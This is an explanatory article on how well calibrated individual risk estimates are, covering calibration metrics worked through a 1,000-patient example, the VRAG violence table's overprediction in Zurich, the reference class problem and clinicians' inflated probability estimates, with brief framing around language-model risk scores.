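# Calibration of language model probability estimates for individual risk judgments

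## What does it mean for a probability about one person to be well calibrated?

An individual risk judgment estimates the probability of an event for one person, such as a 20% chance that a patient returns to hospital within 30 days or a 35% chance that a prisoner reoffends after release. Insurers, doctors and courts have long made such judgments, some from experience and some from statistical formulas fitted to records of earlier cases. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, can now produce these estimates too. A user describes the person in ordinary sentences and asks how likely the event is, and the model replies with a percentage. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) gives the example of an employer who shows a model an applicant's CV and asks how likely the applicant is to do well in the job.

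Probability estimates are well calibrated if they match how often the events happen. For example, on days when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

Some terms make this exact. The probability that an event happens to a person is an outcome probability. A risk score is any number between 0 and 1 that someone or something offers as an outcome probability, whether it comes from a formula, a nurse or a chatbot; the name does not imply that the number is right. Write Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the event happens and Y = 0 if it does not. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, then define a score as calibrated at the value r if

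P[Y = 1 | score = r] = r,

and as calibrated outright if this holds for every r. The vertical bar means "among people whose". Gather everyone with a score of 20%, and 20% of them should have the event.

### Three forecasters, one thousand patients

Suppose 1,000 patients leave a hospital and 100 of them return within 30 days. The base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome, is 10%. On the day each patient left, three forecasters estimated the probability that the patient would return within 30 days.

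Forecaster A gave each of the 1,000 patients a 10% chance of coming back. Forecaster B read the records, gave 30% to 200 patients who looked frail, and gave 5% to the other 800. Sixty of the 200 came back, as did 40 of the 800. Forecaster C picked out the same 200 patients but gave them 90% and the rest 40%.

| Forecaster | Score for the 200 (60 return) | Score for the 800 (40 return) | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
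|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| B | 30% | 5% | 0 | 0.72 | 0.080 |
| C | 90% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures miscalibration. People are sorted into bins by score, and the ECE is the average gap between a bin's average score and its observed frequency, weighted by the number of people in each bin. A and B have no gaps. C is 60 points too high for a fifth of the patients and 35 points too high for the rest, so its ECE is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.40.

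Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well the scores rank people who have the outcome above people who do not. The usual measure is the AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a random person with the outcome has a higher score than a random person without it. This example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. B ranks the returning patient higher in 60 × 760 = 45,600 of them and ties in 38,800. Counting ties as half, its AUC is 65,000 / 90,000, or 0.72. A ties in every pair, so its AUC is 0.50, the same as random guessing.

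C has exactly the same AUC as B, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a formula that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, even though a woman at extreme risk would then seem to need no major surgery.

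The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and what happened, with lower values better. It depends on both calibration and discrimination. For A, the 100 patients who return contribute (1 − 0.1)² each and the other 900 contribute (0 − 0.1)² each, which averages to 0.090. B's 0.080 comes entirely from variation in outcomes within its two groups. If 30% of a group return, someone who knows only which group a patient is in cannot do better than predicting 30%. C's 0.25 is the same 0.080 plus 0.17, the mean squared gap between C's scores and the true rates of the groups. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the general version of this split. They also point out that, in practice, someone who sees only a large squared error cannot tell how much of it is the forecaster's fault and how much is chance.

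A Brier score also means little without the base rate. Predicting the base rate for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.25 when half the people have the event and 0.09 when a tenth do. C's score of 0.25 is what a forecaster would get here by answering 50% for everyone.

So A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a nurse who has time to telephone only 200 patients and must choose which ones. C would help her choose just as well as B would. But C gives an estimate of 2 in 5 for 800 people whose risk is 1 in 20, which would mislead anyone who plans around it.

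### Too high, or too extreme

C's scores average 50% in a group where 10% return. This is called overprediction, which means the probabilities are too high on average. Overconfidence is a different fault, in which probabilities are too close to 0 or 1 for the evidence. A fourth forecaster, D, is overconfident without overpredicting. D gives each of the 200 frail patients a score of 46% and each of the other 800 a score of 1%. These scores average 10%, which matches the return rate, but the high scores are too high and the low ones are too low.

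Statisticians separate the two faults with a small regression. They convert each score to log odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and fit

logit P[Y = 1] = α + β × logit(score).

The calibration slope is β, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are spread too widely (overconfidence), and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the base rate. The calibration intercept is the value of α when β is held at 1. It is ideally 0, and a negative value means overprediction. D has an intercept of 0 and a slope of about 0.47. C has an intercept of about −2.8 and a slope of about 0.81, so its main error by far is that its scores are too high overall, though they are also spread slightly too widely.

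(Conventions differ. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* holds the slope at 1 for the intercept, as above, while *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* takes the intercept from the fit with a free slope, which would give C −2.6.)

Real formulas show both patterns. When ADNEX was tested on 894 women it had not been built on, it had an excellent AUC of 0.91, a slope of 0.93 and an intercept of 0.81, so its probabilities had about the right spread but were too low throughout. There were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities added up to. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a formula for blocked coronary arteries that did worse when researchers applied it to patients in Innsbruck. Its intercept was −1.04 and its slope was 0.63, so its risks were too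 high overall and too extreme.

In everyday speech, people confuse sounding unsure with being well calibrated. A doctor who says "maybe 40%" about a patient whose real risk is 5% sounds unsure, but he is overestimating the risk eightfold.

### Why one prediction cannot be calibrated

A gives Ruth, one of the 200 frail patients, a 10% chance of coming back, and B gives her 30%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone cannot settle which number is right for her. Gopalan and Hu make the same point about rain, where one calibrated forecaster can say 60% and another 30% for the same day without contradiction, because each number is an average over a different set of days. Ruth's outcome cannot settle the question either, because both forecasts allow for her coming back or staying at home, and a single case can only disprove a forecast of 0% or 100%.

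Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, reviews the main interpretations of probability for one that gives a single person a true risk, and does not find one. His example is the risk that a man called Sam dies within 12 months. An analyst can match Sam to others of his age, sex, smoking habits and diet and use their death rate. That rate is useful, but it depends on which characteristics the analyst matches on, which is known as the reference class problem. Matching on everything does not solve the problem, because the group shrinks until it contains only Sam. Dawid writes that "there are no such things" as objective individual risks, and gives this as one reason why forecasters should not grade their own forecasts by how close they are to those risks.

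The definition of calibration pools everyone who shares a score, but a tester can choose other groups. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated by the definition. Dawid shows the problem by looking only at the odd days, which are all wet or all dry. Similarly, A forecast 10% for the 200 frail patients, but 30% of them came back. More generally, *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that two forecasters who keep giving different probabilities for the same cases cannot both be right, and that with enough such cases the outcomes will show it.

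B's 30% means that among people whose records resemble Ruth's in the respects B took into account, about 30 in 100 return. The probability depends on the information used, so someone who also knew whether Ruth lives alone might split the 200 further and be right to give her a different number.

Calibration also depends on the population. Suppose a second hospital uses B's method, and frail patients there return at 15% and the others at 2.5%. Every score is now double the actual return rate, though the method has not changed. In the 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues list such differences between hospitals, regions and years among the main causes of poor calibration.

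The same paper defines four increasingly strict levels of calibration. Mean calibration requires only that the average score match the base rate. Weak calibration also requires the scores to have the right spread, so that the calibration intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. Moderate calibration is the definition given above. Strong calibration requires the score to match the observed frequency for every combination of recorded facts, a goal Van Calster and colleagues call utopic. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that, when no two individuals share exactly the same features, no test on a finite data set can verify that a fixed forecasting rule is calibrated for each individual.

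Checking calibration even at the moderate level takes many people. If the true rate among B's 200 frail patients is 30%, the number who return will usually fall between about 47 and 73 by chance alone. The 2019 paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve, which plots observed frequency against score. The thousand patients in this example would not meet that minimum, because only 100 of them were readmitted.

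### Being right about an answer and being right about a person

Much of the research on language model calibration measures answer confidence, the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct, rather than probabilities about individual people. For example, a researcher might ask a model an exam question and then ask how sure it is of its reply.

An exam question has one right answer, so a model with perfect medical knowledge could put 100% on every reply and be perfectly calibrated. Ruth's record does not determine whether she will return. Another patient with an identical record may stay at home while she returns, so even a model that used all the information in both records would have to give them the same middling probability. Cruz and colleagues stress that the best possible predictor would often give low-confidence answers to questions about people, which is why they built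 a benchmark from US census records instead of using exam questions. Good calibration on exam questions shows that a model's uncertainty tracks the gaps in its knowledge, but not whether the model can represent variation among people that no amount of knowledge about the record would remove.

The two quantities are easy to confuse because anyone can convert a risk score into an answer. A score of 5% becomes "she will not return", with 95% confidence. This conversion is harmless for some purposes, but it can reverse a finding. Converted this way, C's scores become "will return" with 90% confidence for the 200 frail patients, which is right 60 times, and "will not return" with 60% confidence for the other 800, which is right 760 times. C's average confidence is then 66% and its accuracy is 82%, so C is *under*confident by 16 points, even though its risk scores average five times the true rate.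 A reader who sees "underconfident" in a paper therefore has to check which calculation it refers to.

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, doesn't distinguish A from B either. Neither ever gives a probability of return above 50%, so both answer "will not return" for all 1,000 patients and are right 90% of the time.

### How a low ECE can flatter

A's ECE of zero reflects a general problem. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that any classifier that ignores its inputs and repeats the overall rate can reach a perfect ECE with no power to discriminate. Similarly, assigning every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy nearly eliminates the calibration error without changing the answers. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that readers cannot detect this from accuracy and calibration error alone, the two measures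 that many papers report.

A forecaster who gives everyone the same probability can even score better on calibration than one who reports each person's true probability. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider people whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. If a forecaster says 50% for everyone, the expected calibration error (ECE) shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A second forecaster reports each person's true probability. Because no two people have the same true probability, ECE compares each prediction with a single outcome, which is 0 or 1 and so at least 1/3 away. The truthful forecaster's ECE is therefore at least 1/3. Grouping nearby predictions into bins reduces this problem, because each prediction is then compared with the frequency across a group, but Hartline and colleagues prove that the constant forecast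 still does at least as well as the truthful one on binned ECE and on the other calibration measures known before their own.

ECE can depend heavily on how the scores are binned. Gopalan and Hu give an example with equal numbers of two kinds of people, those who never have the event and those who always do. If everyone gets a score of 50%, the ECE is 0. If the first group gets 49.9% and the second 50.1%, the scores are slightly better if anything, but the ECE without bins rises to 0.499. With equal-width bins, the ECE is about 0 for an odd number of bins and about 0.5 for an even number, because an even number puts a boundary at 50% and separates the two groups. Cruz and colleagues use 10 bins and *JUCAL* uses 15. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that no method can estimate the unbinned ECE with guaranteed accuracy unless it makes assumptions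 about the data. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore deserve little weight.

The constant-score trick does not work on the Brier score because the score is proper, meaning that no set of numbers does better in expectation than the true probabilities. The Brier score still cannot replace ECE, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have a high Brier score when the outcomes are hard to predict. It is sensible to read a calibration measure alongside the AUC and the Brier score, and to look at the calibration curve, which also shows whether the estimates are too high or too low.

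### What a miscalibrated score does to a decision

Many decisions about people depend on whether a risk estimate is above a threshold. For example, the 2013 American cardiology guidelines recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, for people with a ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease above 7.5%. According to Mishra and colleagues, this threshold implies that the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have had the disease is about 12 times the harm of treating someone who would not. If the risk estimates are too high, people the guideline was not meant to treat will score above the threshold.

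If the hospital sends a nurse to the home of every patient whose predicted risk exceeds 20%, it accepts up to four wasted visits for each visit to a patient who would have come back. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit in the 2024 paper. At this threshold, it is the number of useful visits minus a quarter of the wasted ones, divided by the number of patients scored. With B's scores the nurse makes 200 visits, 60 useful and 140 wasted, for a net benefit of 0.060 − 0.035 = 0.025. With A's scores she makes none, for a net benefit of 0. With C's scores she visits all 1,000 patients and 900 visits are wasted, for a net benefit of 0.100 − 0.225 = −0.125. The hospital would do better without C's scores, even though C has the same AUC as B.

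Someone who knew how C's scores were off could set the threshold at 50% on C's scale and get exactly B's result, but learning how they are off takes outcome data, and moving the threshold to correct for it is a form of recalibration. A calibrated score needs no such correction. Gopalan and Hu prove that someone who has only a calibrated score does best by treating it as the true probability, however bad each kind of error is. Mishra and colleagues prove a narrower result for a single threshold. Among all adjustments that keep people in the same order, a score yields the greatest net benefit if and only if it is calibrated at that threshold. Errors far from the threshold, such as a score of 70% where 90% would be right, don't change anyone's treatment.

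Two British formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease show how much miscalibration can affect treatment decisions. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a test of both on 2 million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC of 0.776 but overestimated the risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would qualify for treatment under QRISK2-2011, compared with 206 under NICE Framingham.

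## How well calibrated are actuarial tables and clinicians?

QRISK2 and NICE Framingham are formulas that turn recorded facts about a patient into a percentage. An actuarial table does this more simply, by using those facts to sort people into categories and giving each person the outcome rate observed in their category. Insurers have long used such tables to price policies, and forensic psychologists use them to estimate how likely someone who has committed a violent offence is to commit another.

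### Building a table from 618 offenders

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) is one of the most widely used actuarial tables. Its developers followed 618 violent offenders with mental disorders for an average of 6.8 years after their discharge from a psychiatric hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. In that time, 31% were charged with or convicted of a new violent offence.

*Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* (Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues, 2014) describes how the VRAG works. The developers looked for characteristics that separated men who reoffended from men who did not, and weighted each one by how well it divided the sample into groups with different reoffending rates. Characteristics associated with less violence than average subtract points. To use the VRAG, an assessor scores a man on twelve items from his files and adds up the points. The totals fall into nine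 bins. The developers used the share of men in each bin who had reoffended as the forecast for anyone who later scores in that bin.

Here are the nine bins, next to the results for a later group of men in Zurich.

| Bin | Total score | Men in Ontario | Reoffended in Ontario (the forecast) | Men in Zurich | Reoffended in Zurich (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −22 or lower | 11 | 0% | 0 | – |
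| 2 | −21 to −15 | 71 | 8% | 10 | 10% (1–38%) |
| 3 | −14 to −8 | 101 | 12% | 22 | 0% (0–11%) |
| 4 | −7 to −1 | 111 | 17% | 41 | 10% (3–22%) |
| 5 | 0 to 6 | 116 | 35% | 41 | 15% (6–28%) |
| 6 | 7 to 13 | 96 | 44% | 43 | 19% (9–32%) |
| 7 | 14 to 20 | 74 | 55% | 34 | 32% (19–49%) |
| 8 | 21 to 27 | 29 | 76% | 8 | 50% (20–80%) |
| 9 | 28 or higher | 9 | 100% | 7 | 43% (14–77%) |

A table like this is always calibrated on the sample used to build it. The forecast for bin 5 is 35% because 35% of the men in that bin reoffended. The other forecasts were set the same way, so the ECE on the original 618 men is zero. It would also have been zero if the developers had grouped the men by the first letter of their surnames, so it is not evidence that the VRAG is a good instrument.

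The forecasts need to be tested on new people, and those for the extreme bins look doubtful even before that test. The forecast of 100% for bin 9 is based on only nine men, all of whom reoffended. The usual 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that a sample leaves plausible, extends down to 70% for this group.

### The same table in Zurich

Rossegger and colleagues began with all 465 offenders whom the Canton of Zurich's justice system was supervising in August 2000, and kept the 206 men they could follow for a full seven years after release. Two psychologists who did not know the men's outcomes scored them following the VRAG manual. The design matched the original study on twelve points, including the offenders' sex and age, the type of offence and the length of follow-up. No earlier replication had matched it on more than seven.

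The VRAG still ranked the men fairly well, with an AUC of 0.72, but its forecasts were far too high. The published rates imply about 75 reoffenders among these 206 men, but only 37 reoffended. The published rate was above the 95% interval for Zurich in five of the eight occupied bins and inside it in the other three. Rossegger and colleagues report an average error of 21 percentage points per bin. The same figures give an ECE of about 0.19.

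They also report a Brier score of 0.18 and call it good, but it is worse than the 0.15 a forecaster would have scored by giving every man an 18% chance of reoffending, the rate for the whole group. If each bin's predicted rate had matched the rate later observed in Zurich, the score would have been about 0.13, though that figure is optimistic because it uses the same outcomes to set the predictions and to score them. So the ordering of the bins is informative, but the percentages attached to them are far enough off to make the forecasts worse than the group rate alone.

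A probation service in Zurich could reasonably use the VRAG to choose which men to watch most closely. But its forecasts would badly mislead a court that wanted to detain men with a risk above 50%, because 49 of the 206 men have a forecast above 50% and only 18 of those 49 reoffended.

The error is mostly overprediction, which has several possible explanations. The Ontario sample came from one psychiatric hospital, while the Zurich cohort included offenders regardless of their mental health, and 11% of the final sample had schizophrenia. Courts had ordered therapy for 64% of them. Record-keeping also differs. Swiss criminal records show a charge only while the investigation is open, so some events that counted as reoffending in Ontario would not appear in Zurich's data. The study cannot show how much each difference contributed.

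Thirty-seven reoffenders is also well short of the 200 that statisticians suggest for a precise calibration curve, so the rates for single bins are rough. The rate for bin 9 in Zurich, for example, is three men out of seven. But the overall gap between 75 and 37 is much too large to be due to chance.

Earlier replications found rates both above and below the published ones. For bin 7, where the forecast is 55%, the observed rates range from 29% to 80%. Some of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted and for how long. One team followed people for a single year and relied on self-reports, while others followed them for five years or more, and some counted convictions but not charges. A forecast of 55% is therefore specific to a definition of violence and a length of follow-up, as well as a population.

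### Why a calibrated formula fails elsewhere

NICE Framingham ranked British patients about as well as QRISK2 but overestimated their risk, an error much like the VRAG's in Zurich. The Framingham equations are based on a study of residents of one Massachusetts town, and heart disease became less common in the decades that followed. QRISK2 is based on outcomes in British general practice records, from patients much like those it was later tested on.

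Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe other reasons a formula can become miscalibrated. University hospitals may see more patients with a given disease than regional hospitals do, and the recorded facts do not capture all of the difference. Treatment changes too. European fertility clinics have moved towards transferring fewer embryos at a time and freezing more of them, which can make formulas that predict IVF success less accurate. A laboratory kit that reads slightly high in one hospital will also raise every risk computed from it.

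A statistical model can also be miscalibrated in the population it was developed on. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* (Pazaras, Siargkas and colleagues, 2026) compared ten kinds of model for predicting which women would develop diabetes during pregnancy, using data on 797 women in Thessaloniki, of whom 14.7% developed it. The best was a plain logistic regression with 31 inputs, 22 of them vitamins and minerals in the women's diets.

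The model had an AUC of 0.664, a calibration slope of 0.56 and an intercept of −1.83 on 160 women held back for testing. Its predicted risks were much too high on average and too extreme. Correcting the predictions with this slope and intercept turns a predicted risk of 50% into about 14%.

These women came from the same clinic and years as those in the training data, so a change of population can't explain the low slope. The more likely cause is overfitting, in which a model with too many inputs for its data treats chance features of the sample as patterns. The training data contained 94 cases of diabetes for 31 inputs, or about three per input. Van Calster and colleagues explain that overfitted models produce risk estimates that are too extreme for new patients, as happened here. The test set held only about 23 cases, so the slope and intercept are uncertain, and Pazaras and colleagues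 advise against using the model for anything but exploratory ranking.

### Does a group's rate apply to one member?

*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) describes in detail, and rejects, a statistical argument that the forensic researchers Hart, Michie and Cooke made in 2007 against applying group risk estimates to individuals. Suppose a court hears that a defendant has a 35% chance of violence because he falls in bin 5 of an actuarial table. The argument is a statistical version of his lawyer's reply that he is one man, not a group, and will either be violent or not.

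Hart and his colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44% for the reoffending rate in bin 5, and a separate interval of 3% to 91% for an individual in that bin. The intervals for individuals in the other bins were about as wide. The researchers concluded that, for individuals, the margins of error made the test results "virtually meaningless".

Both intervals come from a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If a share p of a sample of n people have the outcome, the 95% interval for the true rate is

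(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For a group with p = 0.35 and n = 116, the interval is 27% to 44%. The interval for an individual is calculated with the same p but with n = 1.

That substitution makes no sense, because p in the formula is the share observed in a sample of n people, and for one person that share can only be 0 or 1. The result also doesn't depend on the amount of evidence. If the developers had followed a million men in bin 5 and 350,000 had reoffended, the interval for the group would be very narrow, but the interval for an individual would still run from 3% to 91%. By the same method, the chance of heads on one toss of a coin known to be fair is somewhere between 5% and 95%.

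Imrey and Dawid distinguish two kinds of interval, which helps explain the mistake. A confidence interval bounds a fixed feature of a population, such as a rate, while a prediction interval bounds a future observation. For a man in bin 5, that observation is whether he commits violence, and at a risk of 35% a 95% prediction interval has to include both outcomes. The interval is wide because the outcome is uncertain, so its width doesn't show that 35% is a bad estimate of his risk.

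The critics also point out that if the argument worked against the VRAG, it would in principle work against medical prognosis, insurance rating, loan decisions and the search for oil. Hanson and Howard had already objected in 2010 that confidence intervals for individuals do not help decision-makers judge the accuracy of a risk assessment, and the critics are right on this point.

Hart and his colleagues also argued that, because the intervals for neighbouring bins overlap, the nine bins amount to only three distinct levels of risk, with bins 5 to 7 forming a single "moderate" level. Small bins do give imprecise rates, but overlapping intervals are a poor test of whether two rates differ. Bins 5 and 7 have observed rates of 35% and 55%. If their true rates were equal, a gap that large would occur in fewer than one sample in a hundred.

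A better version of the lawyer's point starts from a model sketched by Imrey and Dawid, in which each offender has his own threshold for violence and meets provocations partly by chance. Each man then has his own risk, and the group's risk is the average of its members' risks. The 35% in bin 5 could come from men who all have a risk of 35%, or from a group in which half have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 60%. The follow-up data cannot separate these cases, because each man contributes one outcome and both groups produce 35 reoffenders per hundred.

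If this defendant comes from a population like the one in Ontario, 35% is the right forecast for someone who knows only his bin, but the table does not establish that his own risk is 35%. A better forecast requires finding out which half of the bin he belongs to. This is not a reason to return to unaided judgment, which was somewhat less accurate than statistical methods in the 67 studies combined in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006).

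A defence lawyer in Zurich would do better to question the source of the 35% figure than to argue about confidence intervals, because the rate among the Zurich men in bin 5 was 15%.

### One person, several tables

Even with good local data, the same person can appear in several tables, which is the reference class problem introduced in the first section. To see how far data can help, suppose 400 men leave prison, and researchers record whether each man is under 30, whether he has a job and whether he reoffends.

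| | Has a job | No job | Everyone in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 25 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 40% |
| 30 or over | 5 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 20% |
| Everyone in the column | 15% | 45% | 30% |

Karl is 24 and has a job. A table based on age gives him 40%, a table based on employment gives him 15%, and a table that uses both gives him 25%. All three are perfectly calibrated on these 400 men.

The combined table gives the best forecasts overall. Its Brier score is 0.178, compared with 0.188 for the employment table and 0.200 for the age table. In the combined table, 25% of men like Karl reoffended, so the other two tables' estimates of 40% and 15% were wrong for them.

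Karl may also have a drinking problem and a sister who has offered him a room, but a table that took these facts into account would have few men in each category. In a category of 12 men, one more or one fewer reoffender changes the rate by about 8 percentage points. Anyone who builds a table has to stop adding facts at some point, and that point depends on how much data they have as well as on the facts about Karl.

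Dawid reaches a similar position by a more general argument. He shows that one can define an essentially unique risk for an individual, but only relative to a stated body of information, and that in most cases nobody can compute it. One of his examples is the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87% because she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene. A table for women in general would have given a far lower figure, which would also have been valid. As she noted, the risk differs from woman to woman, but the 87% figure could still help her decide about surgery.

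The reference class problem is therefore a more serious objection to individual risk estimates than the argument from margins of error, because a percentage means little until someone specifies which facts and which population it is based on. Even so, some estimates are better than others.

### What clinicians say when asked for a number

Clinicians can consider facts that no table records, which should help with people like Karl, but their percentages may still be poorly calibrated. Most of the direct evidence on this comes from vignettes, which are short written cases for which a researcher can look up the right answer.

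Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 primary care practitioners in the United States. About nine in ten were doctors, and just over half were still in residency, the training that follows medical school. Each of them read four cases, such as a 45-year-old woman at an annual check-up with no symptoms and no particular risk factors for breast cancer. They estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the correct ranges from published research. (These are probabilities that a person has a disease now, not that something will happen later, but they are outcome probabilities in the sense used here, since each patient either has the disease or doesn't.)

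| Disease and test | Before the test: median estimate (evidence) | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (below 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

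Every median estimate is too high. Morgan and colleagues summarise the error as a factor of 2 to 10, but two of the errors in their own figures are larger. The median estimate is at least 16 times the probability the evidence supports for breast cancer before a mammogram, and at least 20 times for a urinary infection before a culture.

The survey also shows that practitioners overestimated the risk of disease after a positive mammogram mainly because their estimates before the test were too high. A test result should multiply the odds of disease by a fixed factor, the likelihood ratio, which depends on how accurate the test is. Morgan and colleagues compared each person's odds before and after the result to work out the factor that person had in effect applied. For a positive mammogram, the median factor was 44, somewhat above the 13 to 33 in the literature. Had the practitioners started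 from 0.2% or 0.3% instead of 5%, the same factor would have given them roughly 8% to 12% instead of 50%, close to the right range of 3% to 9%.

For the exercise test, by contrast, the practitioners applied a factor of 21 when the right one is between 2 and 3, so their estimates would have been badly wrong from any starting point. For a clear mammogram, the median factor was 1, as if the result carried no information.

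One question left out the clinical detail and asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test catches every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The median answer was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because 1,000 people would include one true case and about 50 false positives.

In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) adapted the survey and used it to interview 414 family physicians in Istanbul in person. The physicians averaged 17 years of experience, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the results. Their median estimate of the probability of breast cancer before a mammogram was 10%, while the evidence suggests about 0.2%. For cervical cancer before a smear test, the median was 5%, against 0.01%. The estimates were too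 high at every stage in all six scenarios, and the median answer to the question about the abstract disease was again 95%.

Some of the reference answers in the Istanbul study are open to doubt. The reference probability of COVID-19 falls from around 50% before a PCR test to 0.04% after a negative result, which would require a test that misses fewer than one infection in a thousand. The two surveys also imply different likelihood ratios for a positive chest X-ray, about 2.6 in the American one and 1.3 in the Turkish one. The errors for pneumonia and COVID-19 might therefore be smaller if measured against better reference answers, but those for cancer screening are so large that no plausible correction would remove them.

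### Overprediction, and a separate question about confidence

Practitioners in both surveys overestimated risk, even for low-risk patients, as with the 5% for breast cancer after a clear mammogram. Overconfidence, in the sense of giving probabilities that are too extreme, would have made their estimates for these patients too low. The median of 95% for pneumonia after a positive X-ray looks overconfident on its own, but the same practitioners gave 50% after a negative X-ray, when the evidence supports 10% to 19%. Neither survey followed real patients, so neither can provide an AUC or a calibration slope to compare with those of the VRAG.

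Doctors do not always overestimate probabilities either. In *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues (2020) gave general practitioners in Switzerland and the United States vignettes about appendicitis and sore throats. They took the correct probabilities from standard scoring systems, the Alvarado score for appendicitis and the McIsaac score for streptococcal throat infection. For sore throats, 39% of the estimates were too high and 22% too low. For appendicitis, 10% were too high and 61% too low.

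The appendicitis result may partly be another case of the reference class problem. Alvarado developed his score on patients in hospital with suspected appendicitis, and the same signs may well be weaker evidence of appendicitis in someone who visits a local practice.

Psychologists have more often studied answer confidence, or how sure clinicians are that their judgments are correct. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies, with 1,485 clinicians in total, of judgments about mental health or personality. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.15 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.24). Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that confidence is better calibrated than scholars had assumed.

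The correlation is positive but tiny, and it doesn't measure calibration as defined here. Imagine a clinician who is 95% sure when she is right and 90% sure when she is wrong, and who is right half the time. Her confidence tracks her accuracy perfectly, and she is still overconfident by more than 40 points. What a correlation of 0.15 does show is that a clinician's air of certainty is a weak guide to whether the judgment is correct. (In a 1965 experiment by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp, clinicians grew more confident as they read more about a case while their accuracy barely changed.)

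### Are the doctors really that wrong?

One reply is that the doctors were answering a different question. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, suggest that the people in Morgan's survey may have folded the cost of a missed diagnosis into their numbers. A doctor who thinks "I can't afford to miss this" may write 50% where she believes 6%. If so, one can work out how much worse she considers a missed case than an unnecessary treatment by dividing the odds she stated by the true odds:

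r = [p(stated) / (1 − p(stated))] ÷ [p(true) / (1 − p(true))].

Nixon and colleagues use the survey's figures to calculate ratios of 15.8 for pneumonia, 16.7 for breast cancer and 21.4 for heart disease. They think these ratios reflect reasonable attitudes to risk, and they derive a similar ratio of 14.7 from older research on doctors' attitudes to pneumonia. They say they have not tested the idea on clinicians.

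The survey allows a rough check because the same practitioners also gave estimates before the test. For breast cancer, applying the ratio of 16.7 to the true risk before a mammogram predicts a stated figure of 3% to 5%, which fits the median estimate of 5%. For heart disease, the ratio of 21.4 predicts 18% to 50% before the exercise test, but the median estimate was only 10%. A doctor might weigh the harms differently, though, when the next step is a test and not a treatment.

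Answers to the question about the abstract disease are harder to explain this way. An answer of 95% would imply that a missed case is about 950 times as bad as a false alarm, even though the disease has no name or stated harm. A simpler explanation is that people saw that the test correctly clears 95% of healthy patients and repeated that number. So the greater harm of a missed case may explain some of the overprediction, but probably not all of it.

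If Nixon and colleagues are right, doctors' percentages still can't be used as outcome probabilities. A hospital that sets a treatment threshold has already weighed the harm of missed cases against the harm of unnecessary treatment. If its doctors have also built the harm of missed cases into their percentages, the hospital counts it twice and treats too many people.

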